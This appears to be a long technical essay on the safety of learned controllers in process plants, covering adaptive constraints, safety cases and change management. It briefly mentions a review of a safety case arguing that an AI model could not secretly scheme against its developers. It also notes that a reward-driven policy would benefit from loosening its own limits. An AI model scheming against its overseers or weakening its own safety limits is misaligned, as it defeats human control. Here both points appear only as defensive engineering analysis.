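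Engineers can rank the constraints instead of assigning penalty weights to them. Suppose the valve is healthy and can close in 10 seconds, but maintenance staff prefer it to take at least 20 seconds to avoid pressure surges in the pipe. At 1.75 m and full inflow, a 20-second closure would raise the level by 0.20 m and trip the tank. If the operating limit ranks first, the controller finds the smallest possible excess over that limit, which is zero, and then chooses the slowest closure that keeps it at zero, which takes 15 seconds. If the surge limit ranks first, the controller takes 20 seconds and causes a trip. That could be the better choice if a surge might burst the pipe, so the ranking has to come from the hazard analysis.

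In reinforcement learning, "soft" can instead mean limits the policy has to meet only on average, as in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. Readers can therefore infer little about a controller's safety from a claim that it uses soft constraints until its designer explains which kind they are.

### When the plant can recover

A relaxation is recoverable if the plant can return within its limit without lasting harm, using equipment that still works. At 1.93 m with the inlet shut, the tank level is stable and customers will eventually draw it down. If customers are unlikely to draw petrol for days, the owner needs a drain or a rule for how long the level may stay above the limit. An overflow is not recoverable because the valves cannot return spilled petrol to the tank.

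In some reactors, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it once the temperature passes a certain threshold. The temperature then keeps rising whatever the controller does, well before any damage is visible. Engineers have to find that threshold and set the cap on slack safely below it. They also have to repeat the calculation when cooling weakens, because the threshold falls. For example, a fixed allowance of 5 °C that is harmless with clean cooling pipes can be disastrous once they foul.

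### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City restarted a unit with a 52 m tall distillation tower. They pumped liquid into the tower for three hours while almost none left it. The tower overfilled, its relief valves opened, and flammable liquid escaped through a stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The written procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the level transmitter read 50%, or about 2 m. The transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom. The CSB studied records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the last one. The level rose above the transmitter's range in 15 of them and was out of range for more than an hour in eight. The high-level alarm was active for over 50 hours in total and the low-level alarm for about five.

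The operators did this because the level swung widely during start-up, and if it dropped too far, the flow to a furnace would stop. That could damage the furnace and would shut the unit down again. They exceeded one limit to avoid what looked like a worse outcome, and the argument for temporarily relaxing constraints is the same.

But they had no cap on the excess and no time limit, and they could not measure the level once the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. On the day of the accident, the miscalibrated transmitter showed 78% and falling while the liquid stood at 48 m. A separate high-level alarm failed, and the tower had no automatic shutdown for high level. Managers had not investigated any of the earlier start-ups, and the refinery's list of safe operating limits included no upper limit for the tower's level.

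This is strong evidence that an informal exception can become normal practice. Learning limits from operating data carries a similar risk. Levels above the transmitter's range were normal in those 19 start-ups, so a program trained on them might have set its limit to allow such levels.

The accident is much weaker evidence against relaxing a constraint by an amount that engineers have reviewed and capped. The tower lacked a reliable measurement and an independent trip, and a controller with slack variables would need both. The CSB also found poor communication between shifts, too few staff and probable fatigue, so the habit of overfilling can't by itself explain the accident.

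The case does not support leaving limits unchanged either. In 2003 the refinery lowered the tower's maximum operating pressure to 40 psi (2.8 bar), but its safety documents still listed 70 psi (4.8 bar) two years later. The equipment had changed, and the old limit had become dangerous. The 50% level rule was flawed for a different reason, as it did not allow for the swings operators faced at nearly every start-up. A proper review could have produced a start-up limit they were able to follow.

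Reviews can also be too narrow. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, notes that the refinery did not review the safety effects of its budget and staff cuts. The CSB asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to require such reviews, and this was the only one of its 26 recommendations from the accident still open in 2025. Likewise, if the tank's 1.80 m threshold relies on a technician inspecting a slow valve within hours, abolishing the night shift makes the threshold less safe even though the equipment is the same.

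### A procedure for deciding

The first step is to establish which level is changing. A request to "relax the level constraint" could mean raising a threshold after fitting a smaller pump, which is harmless if the measurements are right, or raising the trip setting, which might cause a spill.

Whether a change makes a constraint stricter or looser depends on the hazard. Lowering a limit makes it stricter if it is a maximum level and looser if it is a minimum. Some changes reduce one risk and increase another. If the tank supplied cooling water to a reactor, lowering the maximum-level threshold from 1.80 to 1.65 m would reduce the risk of overflow but also remove up to 150 litres from the reserve, which is up to two and a half minutes of cooling at a draw of one litre a second. Software shouldn't make such a change automatically unless engineers have already compared the two risks.

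Authority and proof then follow from the level and the direction.

| Level | To make it stricter | To make it looser |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow requirement | New hazard analysis and probably a new design | Not while the tank and its contents stay the same |
| Trip setting | Reviewed change, with a test of the trip | Reviewed change, with a new calculation of the margin and a test |
| Operating limit | Supervisor, after checking for conflicts with other limits | Reviewed change; brief excess only within a cap approved in advance |
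| Enforcement threshold | Software, immediately, using the approved formula | Software or staff, using the approved formula, after a confirmed measurement |

The table does not include the learned policy. A policy rewarded for deliveries would benefit from looser limits, so it should have no way to change them. Separate code should calculate the threshold from measured values and stop filling if a value falls outside the range that engineers validated. For example, if they validated valve closing times only up to 25 seconds, the code should stop filling when the valve takes 30, even though the formula would still return a number.

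If maintenance staff repair the slow valve, they may want to restore the old threshold. Pilz explains that engineers measuring a machine's response time under ISO 13855 take the highest of ten measurements, and the same rule would suit the valve. Staff would time ten full closures while the level is low. If the slowest takes 11 seconds, the formula gives a threshold of 1.79 m, which a supervisor can approve the same day.

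Staff should count temporary excesses as well as limit their size. If the controller uses its slack once after a sudden fault, staff should repair the fault and restore the normal limit. If it uses slack at every third filling, the plant no longer matches the assumptions behind the limit, and the owner should request a review before operators come to regard 1.93 m as normal.

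## Methods that adapt constraints to changing dynamics

Software that adjusts a limit needs an estimate of the plant's condition and a rule that turns this estimate into a limit. For the tank, the estimate is the valve's closing time and the rule is a one-line formula. Many systems have no such formula, so researchers have tried to learn the estimate, the rule or both from data. The learned methods mostly tighten limits when conditions look dangerous. A method that relies on mathematical proof instead starts with a strict limit and loosens it as measurements come in.

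### LILAC+

In May 2026 Tomashevskiy proposed LILAC+, a safety layer for a simulated car that has to merge onto a motorway. The operating conditions, which the paper calls the context, are the density of traffic, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the sensors. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It detects the current conditions and forecasts the next ones from how often each set of conditions has followed another.
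2. It sets the required gaps, time to collision and closing speed for those conditions.
3. It divides the speed of the forecast change by the speed of change the system can handle, which it estimates from recent changes that didn't force it to use its fallback. If this ratio, ρ, exceeds 1, it tightens the limits further.
4. It turns what remains of a total safety budget into a limit on the cost of the next step.
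5. It applies the policy's action if the action meets every limit. Otherwise it substitutes one that does, or a conservative fallback.

The limit in step 4 is

τ = (B / N) / (1 + αR + β·max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the remaining budget, N is the number of steps left, R is the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. With 20 units left for 1,000 steps, τ is at most 0.02, and it falls to 0.01 if αR equals 1. A policy therefore can't use its whole budget in one burst, which an ordinary expected-cost budget would allow.

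This rule has limited use for the tank. If a step above 1.90 m has a cost of 1 and any other step has a cost of 0, every τ below 1 forbids all violations, so the budget becomes a hard constraint. If the cost is valve wear, the rule could block a fast closure because the closure would use too much of the allowance at once. LILAC+ requires an action to meet all the limits together, so engineers would have to make sure that a wear limit could never prevent an emergency closure.

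| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

On average over 30 runs with strongly changing conditions, fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations, and LILAC+ removed two-thirds of the rest while earning 8% less reward than fixed constraints. A stricter fixed limit might have achieved much the same, since it would also have reduced both violations and reward. Comparing LILAC+ with several fixed limits would show whether it does.

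The test also omits the hardest part of the problem, because the detector reads the current conditions directly from the simulator. On the tank, this would be equivalent to always giving the monitor the valve's true closing time, which a real monitor would have to estimate from noisy measurements. The results provide little evidence about when a limit can safely be loosened, because the ratio ρ can only make limits stricter.

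### Changes that outrun adaptation

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the ratio ρ into a separate method. One neural network summarises recent driving as a point in an abstract space, and another forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance between the two points, A, measures how much adaptation the change will require. The system's capacity, C, comes from training runs. The program collects the changes after which violations stayed below a tolerated rate and takes a high quantile of their sizes. The highest predicted risk an action may have is then

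τ = τ₀ − λ·max(0, A/C − 1)

Suppose the normal limit τ₀ is 0.10 and λ is 0.04. If the forecast change A is 1.5 times the capacity C, the limit drops to 0.08. A filter replaces actions whose risk exceeds this limit, and the training program can also subtract a penalty from the reward when A exceeds C.

The estimate of C does not account for failures. If the car coped with only 10 of 100 large changes, those 10 would still raise C, and the 90 failures would have no effect. A safer value for C would be the size below which the car coped with nearly all changes.

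The July 2026 paper tests the method on the same merging task with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation.

| Period | Neither | Penalty only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 steps after a change | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Worst 1,000 steps | 8.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |

The filter clearly helped, but it may not have helped the car recover from changes in conditions. Conditions changed every two steps on average, so the first 1,000 steps after one change included about 500 others. The paper reports no rewards and doesn't compare the filter with a fixed constraint, so a car that simply drove more cautiously might have done as well.

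The idea is still useful for a plant with a frozen policy, where the monitor, rather than the policy, has to keep up with changes in the plant. With the 40-second threshold, the tank's monitor takes about four hours to detect that the valve's closing time has increased from 10 to 15 seconds. If the valve could deteriorate that much in an hour, a threshold based on the monitor would often be out of date, and the owner would need a fixed threshold with enough margin for the slower valve.

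### Forecasting the constraint itself

Tomashevskiy (September 2026) assumes that conditions stay the same during an episode and change between episodes. One network infers the current conditions from the first few steps of an episode, and another forecasts the conditions in the next episode. Conformal prediction then uses past forecasting errors to set a region around the forecast that should contain the true conditions with probability 1 − α.

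A third network predicts the car's clearance, which is its distance from the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. The prediction is set low enough that the real clearance should fall below it with probability at most q. The filter generates many sequences of steering and braking and keeps those whose predicted clearance stays above a margin under the worst conditions it samples from the region. If no sequence qualifies, the car falls back on a cautious action such as braking in its lane.

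The main comparison used merging traffic in which conditions had a 30% chance of changing after each episode.

| Method | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on current conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast without conformal prediction | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

This is better evidence for adaptation than the LILAC+ result, because the full method had fewer collisions and earned more reward than the fixed constraint, which extra caution alone is unlikely to explain. But even when conditions never changed, the safety layer reduced collisions from about 5.5% to 0.21%, so some of the benefit probably comes from planning ahead rather than from adapting to change. The experiments used only three random seeds.

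The paper proves that the probability of losing the safety margin within n steps is at most α + nq if both predictions are as reliable as claimed and the filter finds a valid sequence. That guarantee is hard to use over a year of operation. At one step per second and n = 10, a year contains about 3.2 million such periods. To limit the yearly probability to 0.1, α + nq would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and conformal prediction at that level needs more than 30 million past episodes for calibration.

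### Policies that keep learning

An owner could instead keep the limits fixed and retrain the policy as the plant changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, an April 2026 study from Vanderbilt University, tested eight algorithms in this setting. A simulated two-legged runner repeatedly lost and regained a front or back leg while its speed limit stayed the same. A four-legged robot lost two legs at a time. A robot arm had to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug.

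A network that learns to run without its back leg may overwrite the weights it needs for running with both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduces it by adding a penalty to the training objective:

Σ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training under the earlier condition, and Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was to the earlier behaviour. The study's Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. In the table, forgetting is the drop in reward when a condition returns, as a share of what the policy had gained by learning. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm with no protection against forgetting or violations.

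| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,000 |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 69,000 |
| Lagrangian method with PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,000 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,000 |

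CPO kept the runner's cost low but had the most forgetting. Safe EWC did best on the runner, with the lowest cost and little forgetting, but the arm trained with it completed only 14% of the tasks. The arm trained with the Lagrangian method had an even lower cost because it did almost nothing. Costs varied greatly between runs, especially for the arm, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

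The most important result for a plant owner is that violations increased when the task changed, even though the safety rule stayed the same. The arm controlled by CPO tipped the mug more often when it switched from the tap task to the button task, and again when it later returned to the button task. Safe EWC avoided this increase. Another variant gave less protection to weights associated with violations, to try to make the network forget unsafe behaviour. Its cost on the runner was 6,294, so forgetting unsafe behaviour was not enough for it to learn to act safely.

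The study makes the problem easier by telling the algorithms when each change happens. The changes are also abrupt, whereas a pipe fouls over months. The researchers used soft constraints and left open the problem of limits that a policy must never break. An owner who retrains the tank's policy after fitting a new pump should therefore expect more bad commands at first, so the filter has to be ready for the new pump before the policy is.

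### One proof for a family of plants

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relies much less on learning. Engineers write a rule for safe actions that includes bounds on the plant's unknown properties, and prove once that the rule works for every plant within those bounds. Software then narrows the bounds during operation.

One of their examples is a train at position x with speed v that has to stop before a point e. If the brakes slow it by at least b, the train can still stop in time when

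x + v²/(2b) ≤ e

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s and the engineers can initially guarantee only b = 0.5 m/s². The shield must then reserve 400 m for braking. If measurements show that b is at least 0.8 m/s², it needs to reserve only 250 m, so the train can start braking later. The tank's condition has the same form, h + q²/(2r) ≤ 1.90, where the level h replaces the position, the inflow q replaces the speed, and the rate r at which the valve reduces the inflow replaces the braking rate b.

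The engineers have to prove that the rule keeps the plant safe, that it always leaves at least one permitted action, that better information never makes a safe state unsafe, and that each way of calculating a bound is valid. The safety requirement itself must not include any of the estimated bounds, so data can change how far from e the train starts braking but can't change e itself.

Measurements contain noise, so the software averages several of them and adds an allowance. For n independent measurements whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the upper bound is

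average + z·σ/√n

The number z depends on ε, the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Each update uses part of a total error budget, and once the budget is gone, the shield keeps its last bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that if the plant matches the model, it stays safe indefinitely with probability at least 1 minus the total budget.

A learned policy may decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must make both choices before seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones, like a technician who times a valve ten times and records only the fastest result. The software also uses each measurement in only one update.

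| Simulated test | Reward without a shield | Reward with a fixed shield | Reward with an adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied routes with irregular slopes | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge in the dark | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

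Neither the fixed nor the adaptive shield allowed any crashes, so the benefit of adapting was better performance. The proof predicts no crashes when the simulator meets its assumptions, so this result is not evidence that a real train would meet them.

The four case studies required proofs of 32 statements. A proof assistant proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and the other five each took an experienced user less than an hour. Running the shield added at most 15% to training time.

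### An adaptive barrier for a wearing valve

Engineers can apply the same idea to the barrier function that protects the tank. A robust barrier function assumes the worst possible value of an uncertain property. An adaptive barrier function replaces that value with a new estimate as data arrive, and it needs a bound on the estimate's error to remain safe.

If the owner allows closing times of up to 25 seconds, the filter has to use 25 seconds until somebody measures the valve. Suppose staff time full closures with a typical error of half a second, and the owner accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is wrong, so z is about 4.75.

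| Evidence | Upper bound on closing time | Enforcement threshold at full inflow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 s | 1.65 m |
| One closure, timed at 10 s | 12.4 s | 1.776 m |
| 25 closures with an average of 10 s | 10.5 s | 1.795 m |
| The same 25 closures, 30 days later | 13.5 s | 1.765 m |

The last row assumes that wear adds at most 0.1 seconds a day. The bound then grows by 3 seconds in 30 days, and the threshold falls unless somebody measures the valve again. Feng and colleagues do something similar for a train on a track of unknown slope. A slope measurement becomes less informative as the train moves away, so the shield widens its bound at a rate set by how sharply the slope can change. In their models the unknown properties themselves never change during a run, so engineers would have to extend the proof to cover wear over time.

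The owner can update the bound regularly with little risk. If staff repeat the 25 closures every week, the probability of at least one wrong bound in a year is at most 52 in a million. This figure covers only random timing errors. If a position switch always reports the valve shut one second early, averaging doesn't remove the error, and the threshold will be 1 cm too high. A damaged seal that adds 5 seconds to the closing time in one afternoon also violates the assumption about wear, so the tank still needs the monitor that times small valve movements.

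Tightening the threshold can also leave the plant already past it, as when the valve slowed at a level of 1.68 m. This can't happen while the inlet is shut, because the margin is then 1.90 − h and doesn't depend on the valve's speed. Scheduled updates should therefore take place with the inlet shut.

### Why a proved formula is easier to certify

An assessor can check the tank's formula, the range of closing times it covers and the statistical rule for updating the bound. All three stay the same as the valve wears. If the filter acts at 1.765 m, the assessor can trace that threshold to particular measurements. The assessor can also find the strictest threshold the formula can produce by testing it at the slowest permitted closing time.

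A learned constraint is harder to check because the quantities it uses may have no physical meaning. If a network describes the plant as a point in a 16-dimensional space, nobody can check that point by measuring it, as they could a closing time. LILAC+ can also keep updating its policy, detector and forecaster during operation, which conflicts with TR 5469's advice that learning should finish before software takes on a role that affects safety. Updating a measured closing time in a fixed formula seems closer to recalibrating an instrument, though an assessor would have to agree.

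The formula has to be written by people who understand the plant. Writing it is easy for one tank but may be impossible for a reactor whose chemistry nobody can describe accurately. A learned constraint could still be useful for such a reactor if it can only tighten a limit that engineers have justified in another way, because a mistaken forecast would then usually only reduce production.

Evidence from industry is still missing. The methods that adapt constraints were tested on simulated cars, trains, aircraft and a mobile robot. The closest result from process control is the 33-minute experiment on three connected water tanks, but that experiment involved learning how an unfamiliar plant behaves, which is a different task from following one that slowly changes.

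### When software may loosen a limit

Letting software loosen a constraint automatically is reasonable if the software has a proven bound on its estimation error, returns to a safe default when that bound no longer holds, and can't move an outer limit. On the tank, the default threshold would be 1.65 m. The software could raise it as measurements justified, but never above 1.80 m, and would have no access to the trip setting of 1.95 m.

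Each of these protections covers a failure that the others miss. Suppose a faulty position switch reports every closure as taking 6 seconds when the valve takes 15. The error bound doesn't help, because the measurements are consistent. With a half-second allowance, the formula would put the threshold at 1.835 m, and a closure starting there would raise the level to 1.985 m if the trip failed. The cap of 1.80 m reduces this to 1.95 m, which is still high enough to trip the tank. A flow meter that showed liquid still entering after 6 seconds would reveal the fault earlier.

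The default protects the tank when measurements stop, for example because a cable breaks or nobody has tested the valve for months. It has to be safe for the worst plant the owner is willing to run, and there must always be an action that carries it out. Cao and colleagues meet the second condition by defining their trusted controller for every state. Such a controller is safe for the worst plant only if it also works after the plant has changed, so engineers have to test it with the slow valve as well as the new one.

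The owner should also check whether loosening the threshold is worthwhile. Raising it from 1.65 to 1.795 m makes another 145 litres of the tank usable at full inflow, but requires regular valve tests and a validated program, and adds one more thing that can fail. For a single tank, a fixed threshold of 1.65 m may well be the better choice. Adaptation makes more sense for systems like the trains, where the fixed shield reduced the reward by about a third or more and the adaptive shield recovered much of that loss.

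## The safety case and the approval of later changes

An assessor will ask why the whole system is safe enough, whether the owner fixes the tank's threshold or lets software adjust it. The owner answers with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It makes claims the assessor can check, such as a maximum number of overflows a year. It also explains why the evidence supports each claim and states the assumptions on which that support depends.

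Some regulators already require a safety case for an entire hazardous site. *Guidelines on Safety Instrumented Systems in Major Hazards Installations* (2020), from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, explains how safety instrumented systems fit into a site's safety case and warns that a system may create a false sense of security if it is not managed properly after installation. The case for a learned controller would be one part of the site's safety case.

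### A safety case for the tank

The main claim is that the tank overflows at most 0.0005 times a year while the learned controller fills it with petrol at up to 0.02 m³/s. Three smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trip faces at most 0.1 demands a year | The filter closes the inlet in time whatever the policy commands, so only a fault in the filtered control loop can raise the level to 1.95 m | The filter's proof, timed closures, and failure records for the gauge, valve and computer |
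| The trip fails on at most 5 in 1,000 demands | Its parts are reliable enough if staff test them every year | SIL 2 design calculations and test records |
| A fault that causes a demand doesn't also disable the trip | The trip has its own valve, power supply and a different kind of gauge | Drawings, a site inspection and an analysis of shared causes |

The third claim lets the owner multiply the other two figures, and 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, which leaves no margin. About 0.075 of the 0.1 demands a year occur when the inlet valve suddenly slows and then has to stop a full inflow before the monitor raises the alarm. All other faults in the loop can therefore cause only 0.025 demands a year, or one in 40 years. A good assessor will ask about this figure first because it is the weakest in the case.

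Each assumption needs a monitor or a regular check, and a response if it stops being true.

| Assumption | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The inlet valve closes in 10 s | Cumulative sum of movement times, and regular full closures | Limit the inlet to half open |
| Inflow stays at or below 0.02 m³/s | Flow meter and fastest measured rise | Stop filling |
| The control gauge reads correctly | Comparison with the trip's gauge | Backup closes the inlet |
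| The filter runs every second | Longest interval between commands | Backup closes the inlet |
| The valve has to stop a full inflow about once a day | Daily count | Recalculate the demand rate |
| The trip works | Yearly test | Stop filling until staff repair it |
| The policy, filter and trip settings are the approved ones | Checksums, short codes that change when a file changes | Backup closes the inlet while staff investigate |

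No monitor can check that the hazard analysis is complete. Staff can only review it and treat every unexpected event at the plant as a sign that the analysis may have missed something.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case from another field, Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model could not secretly work against its developers. It recommends stating the conditions under which a safety case no longer holds, because otherwise even a good one "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change. The tank's table lists physical conditions of this kind, which are easier to measure than a language model's capabilities.

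### Published methods for machine learning

The best-known method for building a safety case for machine learning components comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), provides reusable argument patterns and a six-stage process for producing the evidence. The stages cover the component's scope, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The process involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, lists 34 items of evidence.

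*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. A policy generates its own data by acting, so developers can't prepare a fixed data set. Instead, they write plans for training and internal tests, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see.

Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones.

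| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 tests | Verifiers' 500 random tests | Verifiers' 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the planning stage. This result is a good argument for hidden tests. The evidence for the requirements it passed is also weak. With 1,000 tests, a result of 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, and an average of 15.9 does not rule out missions that far exceed it.

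The paper's formulas also contain errors. As printed, the reward adds 10 points for a collision, and the formula for reaching the goal uses the number that stands for a collision. The results suggest that the program was correct, but an assessor who found these errors in a real safety case would have to check the code.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, has no formal role in a process plant but is another useful model. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. It also calls for developers to measure during operation whether the claims remain true, much as the tank's table does.

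Fraunhofer IKS used the risk management standard ISO 31000 to assess the risks in its robot project for Hitachi. The resulting list of risks and protective measures would provide much of the argument for a safety case.

### What an assessor checks

IEC 61511 requires a functional safety assessment before the hazard is present, which for the tank means before any petrol arrives. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person who was not on the design team. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), the assessors then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

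They check that the trip meets its specification and judge whether the specification is sufficient. They examine records as well as equipment. The 61508 Association wants test records to include serial numbers, since otherwise nobody can tell which items staff tested. A checksum of the weights serves the same purpose for a policy. HSE's *Discipline guidance* allows a site to demonstrate its maintenance with one representative safety function linked to a major accident, and the tank's trip would be an obvious choice.

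Learned controllers are too new for statistics on refused safety cases, but several weaknesses would justify a refusal. One is a claim that doesn't state its operating range. An assessor can't judge such a claim, because a case that covers "the tank" might or might not cover a lighter liquid or a larger pump. Another is a gauge that both the policy and the trip rely on. The two are then not independent, so multiplying their failure probabilities doesn't give the probability that both fail.

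Another ground is a simulator that nobody has compared with the plant. IEC 61511 requires an assessment of the tools used in safety work, such as simulation tools. Imrie and colleagues could treat their simulator as perfect because their vehicle existed only inside it. The tank's owner should replay recorded days in the simulator and compare the simulated levels with the recorded ones, then do the same for a full closure of the valve.

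Many sites would struggle to provide evidence on the demand rate. SLR Consulting's *Functional Safety Assessment Stage 4* reports that older installations generally lack performance monitoring, along with design verification and overall safety management. The tank's counts of high levels and filter interventions would help provide this evidence.

Uncontrolled retraining can invalidate the test evidence. If a supplier can upload new weights remotely, the tests may have been run on a policy that no longer controls the tank. HSE expects owners to control access to software functions and keep backups even for low-integrity instrumented systems, so a learned controller should not be exempt.

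### What counts as a change

Management of change is the procedure for reviewing and approving changes before anyone makes them. IEC 61511 requires it for any change to the safety instrumented system other than a like-for-like replacement. The standard also recommends that owners review changes to ordinary control, equipment and operating conditions that could affect how often the safety system has to act.

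The 61508 Association includes adjusting a controller's set points or tuning among the seemingly simple changes that need control. Retraining a neural network changes far more than retuning a PID loop, so it belongs on the same list. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* argues that changes to the safety system need an impact assessment because its purpose is to find out what the change affects. The same reasoning applies to retraining the policy, even though the policy is outside the safety system.

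If the analysis shows that a change affects safety, the owner returns to the earliest affected stage of the work. For a higher demand rate, that stage is the risk assessment. The 61508 Association adds that the assessment of a modification must start before work begins on site and can finish only after staff have revalidated the modified system.

The second edition of IEC 61511 made several of these duties stricter. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) lists periodic assessments during operation, the collection of data on demands, and full validation after a change to the safety system's application program. The validation requirement applies to the trip's program, so a new policy doesn't trigger it.

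In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures at the sites it covers. A "replacement in kind", which satisfies the existing design specification, is exempt. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, who must authorise it and which operating procedures need revision. Affected staff must be trained before the process restarts. If the change alters the safety information, which includes the upper and lower limits for the process, the employer must update that information and carry out a safety review before start-up.

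OSHA's accompanying guidance, which isn't binding, lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. This makes it hard for a supplier to argue that a retrained policy is a replacement in kind because it meets the same specification. The guidance also recommends a time limit for temporary changes, which otherwise tend to become permanent.

The employer decides who approves a change. OSHA suggests that one authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex one, it suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* recommends that a competent person other than the chair of the hazard study decide whether to repeat the study. It also warns that a change can affect distant parts of a plant. At least one reviewer of a new policy should know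 how the developers trained it.

### Three arrangements for learning after approval

An owner can freeze the policy, retrain it from time to time, or let it keep learning behind a filter that stays the same.

| | Frozen policy | Periodic retraining | Continuous learning inside a fixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor approves | One set of weights | Each new set of weights | The filter, with any possible policy |
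| Evidence about the policy | Valid while the plant stays the same | Repeated for each version | Out of date after every update |
| Response to wear | None | After weeks or months | Possibly within hours |
| Main weakness | Performance may decline | Pressure to approve versions quickly | Nobody has tested the policy that is running |

A frozen policy is the easiest to assess, but it still needs a current safety case because the plant around it changes. Periodic retraining keeps most of the benefits of learning, and the owner can return to the previous version if the new one performs poorly. Retraining becomes burdensome if each approval takes a month and the plant changes every week.

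With continuous learning, the safety case has to hold for the worst policy the program could produce. The tank's case nearly does, because its only assumption about the policy's behaviour is that the valve has to stop a full inflow about once a day. Software could enforce this by limiting the inlet to half open for the rest of the day after the first such closure. It would also need to limit small valve movements, because a bad policy could wear the valve out. Even then, TR 5469 advises against learning during operation unless the controller is separate enough that it can't affect the safety function. For a single tank, the likely gain doesn't justify the effort, and a frozen policy with occasional retraining is the better choice.

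### Retraining the tank's policy

Suppose electricity becomes cheaper at certain hours, and the owner retrains the policy to pump mostly during those hours. In the simulator, the new policy fills the tank faster, and the valve has to stop a full inflow four times a day instead of once.

The filter's proof still holds when the network is replaced, because the filter's margin depends on the level, the inflow and the valve's speed, not on the network's weights. The owner only has to confirm that the new network doesn't delay the filter's calculations.

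Evidence about the old network doesn't apply to the new one, so engineers have to repeat the proofs about its outputs, the search for failures and the tests on the real computer. The detector for unfamiliar inputs also needs new reference data, or it may raise alarms about the new filling pattern.

The demand rate also rises, even though the filter still works. With four closures from full inflow a day, the chance that one happens in the four hours before the monitor detects a slow valve rises from 15% to 47%. If the valve slows once every two years, this causes about 0.24 demands a year. Adding 0.025 for other faults gives 0.26, so the trip may fail on at most 0.0005 / 0.26 ≈ 0.0019 of demands. That limit is still in the SIL 2 band, but the trip was only good enough for a failure probability of 0.005 per demand.

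Testing the trip every four and a half months instead of every year would close the gap. It might be cheaper to test the valve by closing it fully just before each cheap period, so that staff find a slow valve before the fast filling starts. An owner who had built the trip for one demand a year would need neither measure.

### Replacing the valve

Now suppose the policy stays the same but maintenance staff replace a worn inlet valve. The new valve is the same size and also closes in 10 seconds, but it is a quick-opening type, so the flow stays high until the valve is nearly shut. The flow is approximately proportional to the square root of the opening.

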